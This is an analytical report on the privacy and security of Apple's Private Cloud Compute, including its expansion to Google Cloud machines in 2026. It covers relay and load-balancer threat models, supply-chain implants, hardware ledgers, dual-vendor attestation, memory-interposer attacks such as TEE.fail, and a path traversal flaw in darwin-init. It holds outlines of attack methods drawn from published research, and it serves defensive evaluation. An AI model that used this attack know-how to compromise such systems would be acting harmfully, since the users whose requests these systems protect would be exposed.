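Between the relay and the node, only the relay can see who sent a request and only the node can read it. Privacy therefore depends on the relay's operator keeping its records from whoever controls the node. *OpenPcc* likewise states that an attacker on Apple's design needs both the relay and the node to link a query to an IP address. The attacker would need more than that to steer a chosen person's requests to a particular node.

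| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Relay | IP addresses and timing, but no content |
| Load balancer | Can favor a node, but cannot tell which requests come from the target |
| One node | Content of the requests it processes, without IP addresses |
| Relay and one node | Content and IP addresses for the requests that happen to reach the node |
| Load balancer and one node | More requests for the node, but not the target's in particular |
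| Relay, load balancer and one node | Can send a chosen person's requests to the node and read them |

For the last row, an attacker would have to break into at least two organizations, or a government would have to compel them. That is a real obstacle, and it depends less on Apple's honesty than any other part of the design because Apple doesn't run the relay, though it does choose the relay companies.

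A relay can also leak information without anyone's cooperation. In an audit of Google's comparable system, NCC Group (2025) found that timing differences in the relay might identify users under certain conditions, though it rated this as hard to exploit. The finding does not concern Apple's relay, but the problem is general, because someone who sees a message enter a relay and another leave a moment later can guess that they are the same.

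The relay hides the user's IP address but may not hide their rough location. The security company IronCore Labs concludes that the relay prevents Apple from targeting a particular user but not from targeting a region.

### If the load balancer plays favorites

Apple argues that the load balancer cannot bias its lists against a particular user because it receives nothing that identifies the user. This rules out targeting by identity, but the load balancer can still treat requests differently based on anything in their metadata. If only a few hundred people used a certain model, a compromised load balancer could offer the altered node to all of them.

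The load balancer also prefers nodes that are likely to be ready. An altered node might exploit this by always reporting that it was idle. If that put it on ten times as many lists as an unaltered node, it could decrypt 5 percent of requests instead of 0.5 percent, without anyone having tampered with the load balancer.

Apple addresses the risk of a corrupt load balancer by saying that the selection of nodes is "statistically auditable". It does not say in the post who performs the audit, how often, or with what data. Ernst & Young examined controls over the provisioning system, so its opinion is not evidence about how the load balancer chooses among nodes already in service.

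By a rough calculation, if an auditor collected a million lists of 50 nodes from the fleet of 10,000, an honest node should appear about 5,000 times, give or take 70. A node that appeared 50,000 times would be obvious. But if an attacker also controlled the relay and put the altered node on all 200 of the target's lists, the node's total would rise by only about 199, to 5,199. About two dozen honest nodes would score at least that high by chance, so the total would not identify the altered node.

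The target's own device would have much clearer evidence, because the same node would appear on all 200 of its lists when it would be expected on only one. Catching narrow steering would require comparing lists device by device. Because the system is designed to prevent Apple from knowing which requests come from the same device, that comparison would probably have to happen on the device itself.

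### If the request identifies its sender

Removing a user's name from the metadata does little to hide their identity if the prompt contains identifying information, which Dittmar and colleagues point out it can. An email to summarize often begins with the recipient's name and ends with the sender's phone number. The Security Guide's contents list also mentions descriptions of HomeKit Secure Video recordings, which come from home security cameras and may show residents' faces.

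An altered node could search everything it decrypts for a name, an employer or a street address and keep only the matches. Target diffusion does not prevent this, because the filtering happens after a request arrives, but it does limit how many of the target's requests reach the node. If one node in 10,000 were altered, it would most likely process none of the target's 200 requests.

An attacker can also combine filtering with the shared TGT. If one of five requests that share a TGT contains the user's name, the attacker can attribute the other four to the same person, even if they contain only a medical question or a draft contract.

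### If a whole production batch is altered

The favorable odds so far depend on altered nodes being rare. The next table varies the number of altered nodes while keeping the fleet at 10,000 nodes and each list at 50.

| Altered nodes | Chance that at least one could decrypt a given request | Chance that one processes a given request | Chance that one processes at least one of 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
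| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 87% |
| 500 | 92% | 5% | More than 99.9% |

With 500 altered nodes, which could be a single production batch, the attacker would process about ten of each person's 200 requests. Without steering anyone to those nodes, the attacker could collect requests from the whole population, search them for the target's name and use the TGTs to group the results. An attacker who could also copy encrypted traffic and pass it to the altered nodes could read nearly everything.

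The routing therefore depends on the hardware checks to keep altered nodes scarce. The checks also depend on the routing, because without it an attacker could send a chosen person's requests to one altered node, and Apple would have to catch every alteration. Target diffusion forces an attacker to alter many nodes, which gives the checks many chances to find one.

That reasoning fails when every copy of an implant passes inspection for the same reason. If someone corrupted the approved board design, or a supplier put the same malicious part on every board, each node would match its factory record and its neighbors. Apple would certify the whole batch, and the load balancer would send it requests as usual. A larger fleet would not help if the altered share stayed the same. Shorter lists would reduce what the attacker could decrypt from copied traffic, but the altered nodes would still process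 5 percent of requests.

Altered nodes could handle a larger share of a region's requests if Apple installed a batch of them at one site. Suppose all 500 altered nodes went to one data center with 1,000 nodes, and the load balancer served most people in the surrounding region from there. About half of the requests handled at that site would go to altered nodes, although those nodes made up only 5 percent of the fleet. Apple could avoid this by spreading each batch over several sites, but it does not say in its post whether it does.

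## PCC servers in Google's data centers

Until June 2026, every PCC node was a server Apple had designed around its own chip. Apple then began using machines in Google Cloud for some of its most demanding requests, such as those that need complex reasoning or let a model operate other software. These machines have Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and a Google security chip called Titan. Apple says its requirements for PCC have not changed, including the ban on privileged access by administrators and the protection against targeting a chosen user. However, the evidence about the condition of the hardware is different for these machines.

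A device sends requests to Apple's own servers without asking the user. iOS 26 and iOS 27 would ask for permission before sending requests to Google Cloud, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported in July. The companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved or how much capacity Apple has there, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*.

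### What replaces Apple's control of the factory

The Intel and NVIDIA chips both offer confidential computing. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), runs a workload in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host system can't read it. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs isolate work in a similar way. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Titan helps ensure the integrity of the boot process and the hardware platform.

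Apple says it doesn't rely on these features alone. Customers of an ordinary confidential computing service treat the host's operating system as untrusted and usually get no attestation of it. Apple's trusted computing base includes everything from the firmware and the host system to the application code, and Apple promises to publish all the binaries. Apple and Google also developed an open-source host stack, the software that runs beneath the virtual machines. The trusted computing base on the Google machines depends on chips from three other companies, while on Apple's own nodes it consists of one Apple chip and its software.

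Apple announced two measures against supply-chain attacks on these machines: a ledger of the hardware and attestation that depends on more than one vendor. The table compares these measures with the steps Apple described for its own servers.

| Apple's own servers (June 2024) | Google Cloud machines (June 2026) |
|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Ledger of the hardware in the fleet |
| High-resolution imaging | Not mentioned |
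| Seal and tamper switch | Not mentioned |
| Revalidation at the data center | Not mentioned |
| Third-party observer | Not mentioned |
| Node certificate from Apple | Apple approves the software; no mention of a node certificate |
| Attestation by Apple's own chip | At least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data |

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla don't mention imaging, seals or an observer either. Google may well inspect its servers carefully, and Apple may have asked it to, but neither company's announcement describes such inspections. The public reasons to trust the Google machines are therefore almost entirely cryptography and Google's protection of its data centers.

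### What the hardware ledger can show

Apple says the ledger is append-only and cryptographically verifiable, and that it covers "all Google Cloud hardware that is part of the PCC fleet". It does not describe the ledger's structure. The simplest design gives each entry a digest that also depends on all the entries before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data and hᵢ is the resulting digest. If someone altered entry 40 in a ledger of 5,000, digest 40 and every later one would change, so anyone who had saved a recent digest could detect it. Larger logs usually arrange the digests in a tree, so that a reader can confirm one entry out of 5,000 with about 13 digests instead of downloading the whole list.

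Such a ledger can show which machines Apple had admitted by a given date and that no one has edited or deleted an entry since. If someone swapped a listed machine for another, the ledger would not contain the identities of the substitute's chips. If a batch turned out to be faulty, investigators could also trace where its machines had gone, provided the entries record the batch.

The ledger cannot show that a machine was unmodified when Apple listed it, or that it has stayed that way. If a technician attached a probe before or after the listing, the ledger would still hold a permanent, correct entry for an altered machine. Apple's factory images and seals are meant to help with both cases on its own servers, but Apple describes no equivalent for Google's.

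Several other details affect how much the ledger is worth:

- **What an entry covers.** InfoQ reports that Apple tracks "every physical component independently", which goes further than Apple's wording. Apple's phrase would also fit a ledger with one entry per machine, which might not register a replaced memory module.
- **Who supplies the data.** If Apple copies the identities from Google's own equipment database, a false record there will become a permanent false record in the ledger.
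- **Who can read it.** Apple publishes its software log, but its June post does not say that the public can read the hardware ledger or that user devices consult it. If outsiders can't see it, they can't detect a rewritten entry, or a second version that Apple shows to someone else.
- **How Apple retires a machine.** Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only ledger, so Apple has to add a new one that withdraws the machine. Anyone relying on an outdated copy would still accept it.

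### Signatures from two vendors

A root of trust is a component, or the vendor's key behind it, that a verifier accepts as the starting point for checking everything else. On Apple's own nodes, Apple supplies that starting point. For Google Cloud components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots from independent vendors. In simplified form, the rule is:

accept(m) only if V_A(σ_A, m) ∧ V_B(σ_B, m)

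Here m is the measurement of the software, σ_A and σ_B are the signed statements from vendors A and B, and V_A and V_B are the checks on those statements. An attacker who steals a key from one vendor's chip can't pass the other vendor's check. If each check independently had a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of both being compromised would be 1 in 10,000.

In one respect this improves on Apple's own servers, where a single company designs the chip, signs the certificates and runs the service. Flashbots, an Ethereum research organization that runs services on TDX machines, cites Apple's original arrangement in *Mind the Gap* as an example of vertical integration that does not let third parties verify the hardware independently. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), Ivan Krstić, who leads security engineering at Apple,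 presented the new design in June 2026 as a way to minimize trust even in the hardware supplier.

Two independent vendors can still be exposed to the same attacker, because someone standing at the machine can reach both of their chips. Google also makes Titan and runs the data center. If the two roots for some component were Intel and Titan, a group of Google insiders able to misuse Titan's keys would only have to defeat Intel's protection, which researchers have done on machines they could physically open. Apple does not say which vendors it combines for which components.

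### The 2025 attacks on server memory

TEE.fail was the last of three attacks on server memory that researchers published in the fall of 2025, after WireTap and Battering RAM. All three get around the memory encryption with an interposer, a device fitted into the memory connection.

According to Intel's 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail*, WireTap and Battering RAM worked on its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory. They targeted Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel feature that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap required equipment costing under $1,000 and took under 45 minutes. The researchers obtained a signing key, which let them forge attestations that passed Intel's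 standard verification. They used one to join a blockchain's test network and received a secret that its nodes share.

*TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, extends the method to newer machines with DDR5 memory. They tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment. The Ritual practitioner estimates that the method takes about 15 minutes, rather than the three given on Schneier's blog.

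The team extracted several kinds of secret:

- From an Intel machine with the highest trust rating, they took the key that vouches for its attestations, and could then sign false attestations for software running with no protection at all.
- From an AMD confidential virtual machine, they took signing keys used by a common encryption library, despite a newer AMD feature meant to hide the encrypted memory from the host.
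- From an SGX program on a blockchain network, they took a private key that led to the network's master key.

They also defeated the protection of NVIDIA GPUs indirectly. With Intel's attestation already broken, they presented a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The verifier received acceptable evidence from two vendors, but it did not come from one protected machine.

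The attacks on encrypted memory exploit a design compromise. Intel's older client processors encrypted only 512 megabytes of protected memory. To extend encryption to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a deterministic method:

c = E(k, a, p)

Here k is the key, a the memory address, p the data and c the encrypted result. The same data at the same address always produces the same result, so an observer can recognize repetitions without knowing the key and gradually infer what the processor is doing. Adding a fresh value to each encryption would hide the repetitions, but Chuang and colleagues say doing this for so much memory needs more research.

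According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that it still considers physical attacks out of scope, and AMD planned no firmware update. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors, so affected machines will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

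### What the attacks mean for the Google machines

Apple names TDX but not the processor generation. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by TEE.fail, and these are the main families that support TDX, so the PCC machines very probably use an affected type. This makes NVIDIA's claim that its technology lets systems verify "that the infrastructure has not been tampered with" look too broad, because Chuang and colleagues' borrowed attestation shows that a genuine GPU's signature reveals little about the machine around it.

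The published experiments do not include an attack on PCC, which would be harder than the laboratory version. An intruder would first have to get past Google's armed guards, biometric locks and cameras. Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the host's operating system. The operator of an ordinary TDX machine can do that without changing the virtual machine's attestation, but Apple counts the host system as part of the trusted software, so a modified host should fail Apple's checks.

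That last safeguard applies only while the machine is running approved software. If someone had extracted a processor's attestation key before the machine joined the PCC fleet, the key might still be valid afterward, and the machine could look normal inside and out. Photographs of the boards would not reveal the theft once the interposer had been removed. Only a reliable record of who had held the machine, and when, would give Apple reason to suspect the theft.

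Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. This protects the keys if a malicious request takes over the software handling it. The separation would offer less protection against an interposer if both virtual machines used the same server's memory.

The ledger could limit the damage from a stolen key. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places, and Apple's ledger could serve as that list. Suppose the fleet has 5,000 machines and the load balancer treats them all equally. Without a list, an attacker with one stolen key and the ability to register machines might add 500 fake ones and receive about 9 percent of requests (500 out of 5,500). With a list, the forged attestations would normally have to carry the identity of the processor whose key was stolen. If the load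 balancer counted each identity once, the attacker would receive 1 in 5,000 requests, or 0.02 percent. This works only if some component enforces the list, and Apple doesn't say whether that is the user's device, the load balancer or another server.

A ledger that recorded which processor, GPU and Titan chip belong together could also reveal when a server uses an attestation from another server's GPU, because the combination would not match the record. Whether Apple's ledger can do this depends on what its entries contain.

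### Proving where a server is

The attacks require physical access, so a user has good reason to ask who controls the building. An ordinary attestation doesn't show this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that in Google Cloud's standard TDX service, Google adds no signature that ties the processor to its premises. Someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same.

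PCC uses a special platform, so this criticism may not fully apply. A Titan signature would be some evidence that a machine came from Google's fleet, but it would not show that the machine was still in a Google building, because anyone who stole the server would also have its Titan chip.

Intel has proposed a more general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Flashbots describes how it would work:

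1. The cloud provider records the permanent identity of every processor it receives.
2. Each machine generates a platform identity when it first starts, and Intel signs a statement linking that identity to the machine's processors.
3. The provider signs an endorsement saying that the platform belongs to it.
4. The machine's attestations include the platform identity, and the user's software checks that it matches a valid endorsement.
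5. When the provider sells or retires the machine, it resets the platform identity, and the old endorsement no longer matches.

Neither Flashbots nor the Ritual practitioner knew of a working deployment when they wrote. The practitioner had heard that Google was working on a way to link processors to its cloud, and that it might be finished by mid-2026. Apple's announcement doesn't mention proof of location.

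This kind of endorsement has much the same weakness as a hardware ledger. Flashbots calls the endorsement a snapshot that relies on the provider's database and maintenance. If someone stole a machine and restarted it without a reset, the machine could keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider revoked it. A dishonest provider could also endorse a machine and then hand it to an accomplice. The endorsement at least tells users which company to hold responsible for the machine.

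Location also affects which governments can demand access. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that would not have bound Apple. In a June 2026 post on Apple's forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how users could learn where PCC had processed a request and whether a company could keep its requests in one region. Apple's announcement does not cover either point.

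The cryptography would make it harder for Google to obey an order to hand over a user's request, but not impossible, since Google has physical control of the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes a similar view from Dionna Glaze, who led much of Google's effort to make its firmware inspectable and moved to Apple in 2025. Glaze says confidential computing is meant to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive", and that no security layer has ever been bulletproof.

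### Whether the attacks carry over to Apple's chips

Chuang and colleagues report no test of an Apple chip, but two design differences suggest that the same equipment would fail on one. Apple mounts the memory of its M-series chips in the same package as the processor, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. Apple also keeps a node's attestation keys under the control of the Secure Enclave, whereas Intel's design handles its keys in a protected program whose data passes through main memory.

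Neither difference rules out an attack on the server's memory. An attacker who can't steal a key might still want to read the decrypted request from the node's memory. Tapping connections inside a chip package would take more skill and better tools than fitting a device into a slot, but Apple's threat model includes attackers who have both. The old $170,000 estimate for attacking server memory is also a reason for caution, because it proved too high once someone tried to do it cheaply.

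Apple has disclosed fewer physical checks for the Google machines than for its own servers, so users have less public information about how anyone would notice an altered machine. The physical danger to the Google machines is also better documented. They may be no less safe, though, because Google's data centers may be better guarded than some of the shared buildings that hold Apple's servers.

### What Apple had disclosed by December 2026

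Apple promised further details in a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June and in an update to the PCC Security Guide later in the year. Krstić gave the talk in San Francisco, and Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he introduced a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI in it.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
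| 0 | Mainly policies and promises |
| 1 | An isolated, auditable system with a measured startup and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Verifiable transparency, anonymous authentication and protection against targeting |
| 3 | Defenses against sophisticated side-channel attacks and hardware supply-chain compromise, with minimal trust in the cloud provider |

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's summary of the talk, Krstić argued that most systems in use reach Level 1 at best. Apple drew up the scale itself, and neither this summary nor Converge Digest's explains what test a system must pass to show that its supply chain is sound. Both summaries confirm the broad design, and Converge Digest mentions "cryptographically verifiable hardware inventories" and several roots of trust. Neither mentions imaging, seals, tamper switches or an observer for the Google machines.

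The update to the Security Guide would be the natural place to explain what a ledger entry contains and who can check it, but as of early December 2026, Apple does not appear to have published that explanation. In mid-July, the June announcement was still the newest post about PCC on Apple's security blog.

Apple had also warned in June that the Google machines would get the "complete set of protections" only gradually, over a preview period that summer. It did not say which protections were missing at the start. If they included the ledger or the second root of trust, the earliest requests were less protected than the announcement describes.

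The audits on Apple's July list cover only periods before the announcement, so they do not cover the PCC servers in Google's data centers. A later Ernst & Young report would cover those servers only if Apple widened its system description, which is about nodes built on Apple silicon. Even then, if Apple treated Google like its other outside data center companies, the auditor would not test the guards and locks that keep an interposer away from the memory.

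## What outside researchers could inspect and what they concluded

Apple has let outsiders inspect much more of PCC's software than of its hardware. Since October 2024, anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to run a node's software on it, and one researcher who did so found a flaw that could leak sensitive information. No public document shows that Apple has let an outside researcher open a production server, see the factory images or read a tamper switch's records.

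### What Apple has opened

The main tool is the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple says researchers can use it to download each published release, check the transparency log for consistency, start a release, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify or debug the software. Apple has since added to the tools. The Security Guide's contents list, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes "Shadow Tunneling", which replaces a node's cloud applications with stand-ins the researcher controls.

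Most programs run in the VRE exactly as they do on a real node, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and startup process and supply a virtual Secure Enclave and virtual graphics. These changes are unavoidable on a Mac, but they affect the software that interacts directly with hardware. A virtual machine also has no circuit board to photograph or case to seal, so researchers can use it to study how a node handles a request, but not how Apple inspects the physical node.

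Apple also published source code for selected components, licensed only for analysis. It named four projects, which build and check attestations, enforce the rules on the user's device, filter the logs that leave a node, and run the VRE. The four do not include the toolkit that performs the five validation checks before Apple issues a certificate.

| Item | Access for outside researchers |
|---|---|
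| Software images of production releases | Public |
| Source code | Selected components |
| Research environment | Anyone with a suitable Mac |
| Live PCC nodes on Google Cloud | Promised in June 2026 |
| A production server to open | None announced |
| Factory inventory and images | None announced |
| Tamper switch design and records | None announced |

In 2024 Apple gave its auditors and a few security researchers early access to the tools. It did not name the researchers, report what they found or mention giving them any hardware.

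In June 2026 Apple promised researchers access to "live PCC nodes in research mode" through its bounty program (fourth row of the table), with details to follow later in the year. This would let researchers work with real chips instead of simulated ones. But Apple did not say whether they would have physical access to the machines or only connect over a network, and the promise applied to the servers in Google's data centers, not the ones Apple builds. Apple posted nothing on its security blog between the June post and September 15, so it did not announce the start of the program there in that time.

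### Which attacks earn a reward

Apple pays researchers who report security flaws, and it extended this bounty program to PCC in October 2024. Apple's fall 2026 list of categories has the same five PCC rewards as the original announcement.

| Attacker's starting point | What the researcher must demonstrate | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Running unsigned code with any permissions the attacker chooses | $1,000,000 |
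| Remote | Access to request data outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| Privileged network position | Access to request data or other sensitive user information outside the trust boundary | $150,000 |
| Privileged network position | Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Configuration or deployment mistake | Accidental disclosure of data | $50,000 |

Apple's trust boundary separates the protected part of PCC from everything outside it. An attacker with a privileged network position already controls part of the network around the nodes.

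None of these categories covers physical tampering with a server. In 2024 Apple named "physical or internal access" as one of three threats the rewards were based on, but it described this threat as misuse of internal interfaces, and no row of the reward table matches it. Apple's general program pays up to $500,000 for extracting sensitive data from a locked Apple device, but that category fits a stolen iPhone much better than a PCC server, and Apple lists the PCC rewards separately.

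A report about server hardware could still qualify, because Apple says it will consider any issue with a significant impact on PCC. But under its guidelines, Apple rejects theoretical reports and requires a reliable way to reproduce the problem, so a researcher who suspected that someone could open a server from the side without tripping its switch would need a server to demonstrate it.

In its guidelines, Apple also excludes flaws in third-party hardware and tells researchers to report them to the manufacturer. A researcher who found a weakness in one of the Intel or NVIDIA chips that PCC uses at Google might therefore receive nothing from Apple, even if the weakness exposed Apple users' requests.

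### What reviewers said about the hardware checks

Reviewers have paid little attention to the factory steps. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed them in a June 2024 thread on X, saying he couldn't tell whether they would prevent hardware attacks but that they seemed like a start. Most of the thread was about other parts of the design. Green called it "a little suboptimal" that researchers would have to reverse-engineer much of the software because Apple would not publish all the source code. Apple's October release only partly addressed this objection.

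Trail of Bits wrote its review in the same week, using only Apple's announcement. It judged the design excellent by conventional security standards and praised Apple for including an attacker with physical access in the threat model. It did not discuss the inventory, the images, the seal or the outside observer, so its praise doesn't show that those steps work.

Trail of Bits raised two concerns about hardware. It said attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". It also said Apple's graphics processors had received less outside testing for AI work than NVIDIA's, and cited LeftoverLocals, a flaw it had disclosed earlier that year. The flaw lets an attacker who shares a vulnerable machine with a victim read the output of the victim's language model. Apple's M2 chips were still affected at the time, and PCC servers have reportedly used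 the related M2 Ultra.

Target diffusion and the ban on unapproved code would have made LeftoverLocals hard to exploit on a PCC node. But inspection could not have revealed the flaw, because every chip of that model has it.

Two other early assessments add little about manufacturing. Huang (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute (PCC) Initial Threat Modeling*, called the system a giant step forward but saw room for attacks on parts such as load balancers and gateways, which handle requests after a server has left the factory. Schrade, in *Beyond Apple’s Promises*, credited Apple with going "to great lengths" to secure its hardware supply chain, then turned to past weaknesses in trusted hardware generally. Schrade's post appeared on the blog of Arcium, a company that develops its own privacy technology, just after the announcement, when outsiders had little besides Apple's short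 paragraph on which to judge the factory.

The academic work of 2026 does not fill this gap, because Dittmar and colleagues did not examine provisioning, and Husain and Nguyen mention supply chains only in connection with Google Cloud.

### What researchers found in the software

Outsiders have learned much more about the software, partly by testing the live service. Dittmar and colleagues switched off some of a Mac's built-in protections so they could send their own requests to PCC, which Apple did not otherwise allow. They then altered the tokens that authorize a request and observed how the servers responded.

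In one test, the researchers replaced a Mac's tokens with those from another Mac. Apple's documentation said the system verifies that each one-time token derives from the long-lived token sent with it. The servers accepted mismatched pairs, so the system evidently wasn't performing this check.

In another test, Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the long-lived token's signature with zeros. The servers processed the request, although Apple's published source code contains a check that should reject such a token. The researchers concluded that the check exists but appears to be inactive. An attacker still needed a valid one-time token, so the gap did not open the service to everyone. Researchers could find this gap only by testing the running system, not by reading the source code.

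Apple acknowledged the reports and thanked the team. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple then clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

They also found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's promise to keep no user data. This is fairly weak evidence of deletion, because a server could save requests without using them in later answers.

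Husain and Nguyen examined a newer use of PCC called Apple Reference Image, which certifies that a photograph came from a genuine iPhone camera. The phone uploads the raw picture, and PCC checks its signatures and turns it into an ordinary image. In their experiment, a program that secretly kept data needed only about 48 kilobytes per photograph.

Researchers cannot run programs of their choice on production nodes, so they had to build their own model of the system. Their recommendations include an explicit promise not to learn from users' photographs, limits on what a program may store or send out, and independent checks of its behavior.

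### CVE-2026-20685

A flaw found by Drinor Selmanaj is the clearest example of what outside access can achieve. Its number in a public catalog of security vulnerabilities is CVE-2026-20685. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies Selmanaj as the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry. He described the work in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published on July 31, 2026.

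It affected `darwin-init`, the first program that starts on a node after the kernel. Sentry calls this the code that provisions a node, meaning that it installs the operating system's components at startup. This is separate from the provisioning process in which Apple checks a server and issues its certificate. The flaw worked as follows:

1. The node starts, and `darwin-init` runs with full administrator rights.
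2. It reads a configuration that tells it which software bundles to download.
3. It unpacks each bundle into a temporary folder. For some common archive formats, it used the file names in the archive without checking them.
4. A file name can contain instructions to move up through the folders. A specially prepared archive could therefore place a file outside the temporary folder, almost anywhere on the node's writable storage.
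5. The node finishes starting with the attacker's file already in place.

This is a path traversal flaw, a well-known type of mistake. Two safeguards might have stopped it, but the function meant to validate the configuration of these bundles was empty in the published source code. The configuration could also include an optional digest to verify each bundle, which an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave out.

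Selmanaj used the flaw in the VRE to send the node's telemetry, the operational data it reports, to an outside server. The telemetry included data about the processing of AI requests. Apple restricts a node's logs to approved fields, so telemetry should not normally contain the text of a request. However, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple describes the flaw's effect as a possible leak of "sensitive information".

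According to MITRE's record, the attacker needed a privileged network position, so an ordinary user could not have carried out the attack by sending PCC a malicious request. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with Selmanaj's account of writing files as an administrator, though the record was still awaiting full analysis.

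Apple fixed the flaw in PCC Release 5E290.3, which the May 18 record lists, and paid Selmanaj $150,000, the maximum for obtaining sensitive user information from a privileged network position. Selmanaj published the technical details more than two months after the record appeared.

The flaw was in software that Apple had approved, so attestation could not have revealed it to users. Ernst & Young's favorable opinion on the provisioning controls could not rule out such a flaw either, because confirming that staff followed a procedure does not involve searching the node's code for mistakes. Finding such a flaw required someone to examine the software and try to break it, which Apple's tools made possible.

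### Why outsiders cannot test the factory in the same way

Selmanaj had a copy of the software and could feed it a hostile file repeatedly until the attack worked. In an equivalent test of the hardware checks, an outside team would open a finished server, attach a harmless implant, close the server and send it on to the data center. The team would then see whether Apple's staff noticed the change before issuing a certificate.

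Nobody can physically examine a PCC server without Apple's permission, because Apple doesn't sell them. Being able to buy Intel and AMD servers helped researchers break those machines' memory protection. The closest thing to public access is a set of leaked photographs, possibly of a prototype, that iClarified and others reported on in August 2026.

Through a separate program, the *Security Research Device* program, Apple lends approved applicants an iPhone on which they can run any tools and modify the kernel. The loan lasts twelve months and is renewable, and the phone must stay on the participant's premises. Apple could, in principle, lend a retired PCC server on similar terms, but its description of the program mentions only iPhones.

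A loan would let researchers study the seal and the switch, but not how carefully staff compare a delivered server with its factory record. For that, Apple would have to allow planted alterations in its real process. Even a small test would be informative. Suppose an outside team altered n servers in a similar way and staff caught every one. The lowest detection rate p that would still be compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is given by:

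pⁿ = 0.05

For 20 servers, p is about 86 percent. The result would apply only to that type of alteration, and only if staff did not know about the test. Users would still learn more about detection from it than from anything Apple has published.

Apple has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. An attacker who knew which parts of the board the cameras cover and where the tamper sensor sits could more easily design an implant that avoids both. This is a good reason not to publish the factory images, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of planted alterations that staff caught, which would reveal little about the method.

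### Whether users can avoid trusting the manufacturer

Defenders of Apple's approach argue that every computer user has to trust some manufacturer, and that PCC users already type their requests into Apple devices running Apple software. They say that if Apple wanted to read those requests, changing the device's software would be simpler than hiding an implant in a server. In their view, users should judge PCC mainly by how well it protects them from everyone else, including intruders and dishonest employees.

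By that standard, PCC is considerably better than an ordinary cloud service. Suppose 200 administrators of an ordinary service can read customer data, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). PCC gives administrators no such access, so a dishonest employee would have to find a software flaw, tamper with hardware or recruit colleagues.

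A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who reported six years of work on similar systems, accepted that such systems cannot stop some attacks but still considered them immensely useful. In particular, the commenter argued that combining attestation, transparency logs and reproducible builds makes a range of supply chain attacks easy to detect. PCC has attestation and a log, but outsiders cannot reproduce its builds from the published source code, so the argument only partly applies to it.

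Critics respond that Apple vouches for its own hardware, an objection *OpenPcc* also raises. Edera, a security company that compared PCC with confidential computing, points out that Apple controls the supply chain, the nodes and the devices that connect to them. If Apple made a mistake in the factory or acted under a secret government order, no independent party could tell users.

*Sealed Computation* (2019) supports part of this criticism with a theoretical model of cloud computing, in which "sealing" means closing a computation off from outside interference. The paper points out that sealing guarantees nothing about what happened beforehand, and that users cannot trust the sealing mechanism unless they can verify it. The same reasoning applies to a physical seal, which also protects any implant added before the case was closed. The paper's solution is to add an auditor. Apple has added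 one too, but the published audits contain little information about the factory.

The Hacker News user mmastrac suggested that a chip could contain a deliberate back door that grants extra access only when the processor holds a particular set of values. Anyone would be unlikely to trigger it by accident, and software tests would almost certainly miss it. Mmastrac presented no evidence that Apple's chips have such a back door, but argued that outsiders cannot rule it out without an open chip design.

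A hidden change is less likely to be discovered in a PCC server than in an iPhone, which the defenders overlook in their otherwise strong comparison of the two. In its June 2024 post, Apple listed among the advantages of on-device processing that "researchers can inspect both hardware and software". Anyone can buy an iPhone and take it apart, so a company that put a hidden component in many phones would risk discovery by any curious buyer. Only an intruder, or people whom Apple or its data center companies let near the machine, could see a hidden component in a PCC server. Users may trust Apple's intentions equally in both cases, but they have much less chance of catching a mistake or a betrayal in the server.

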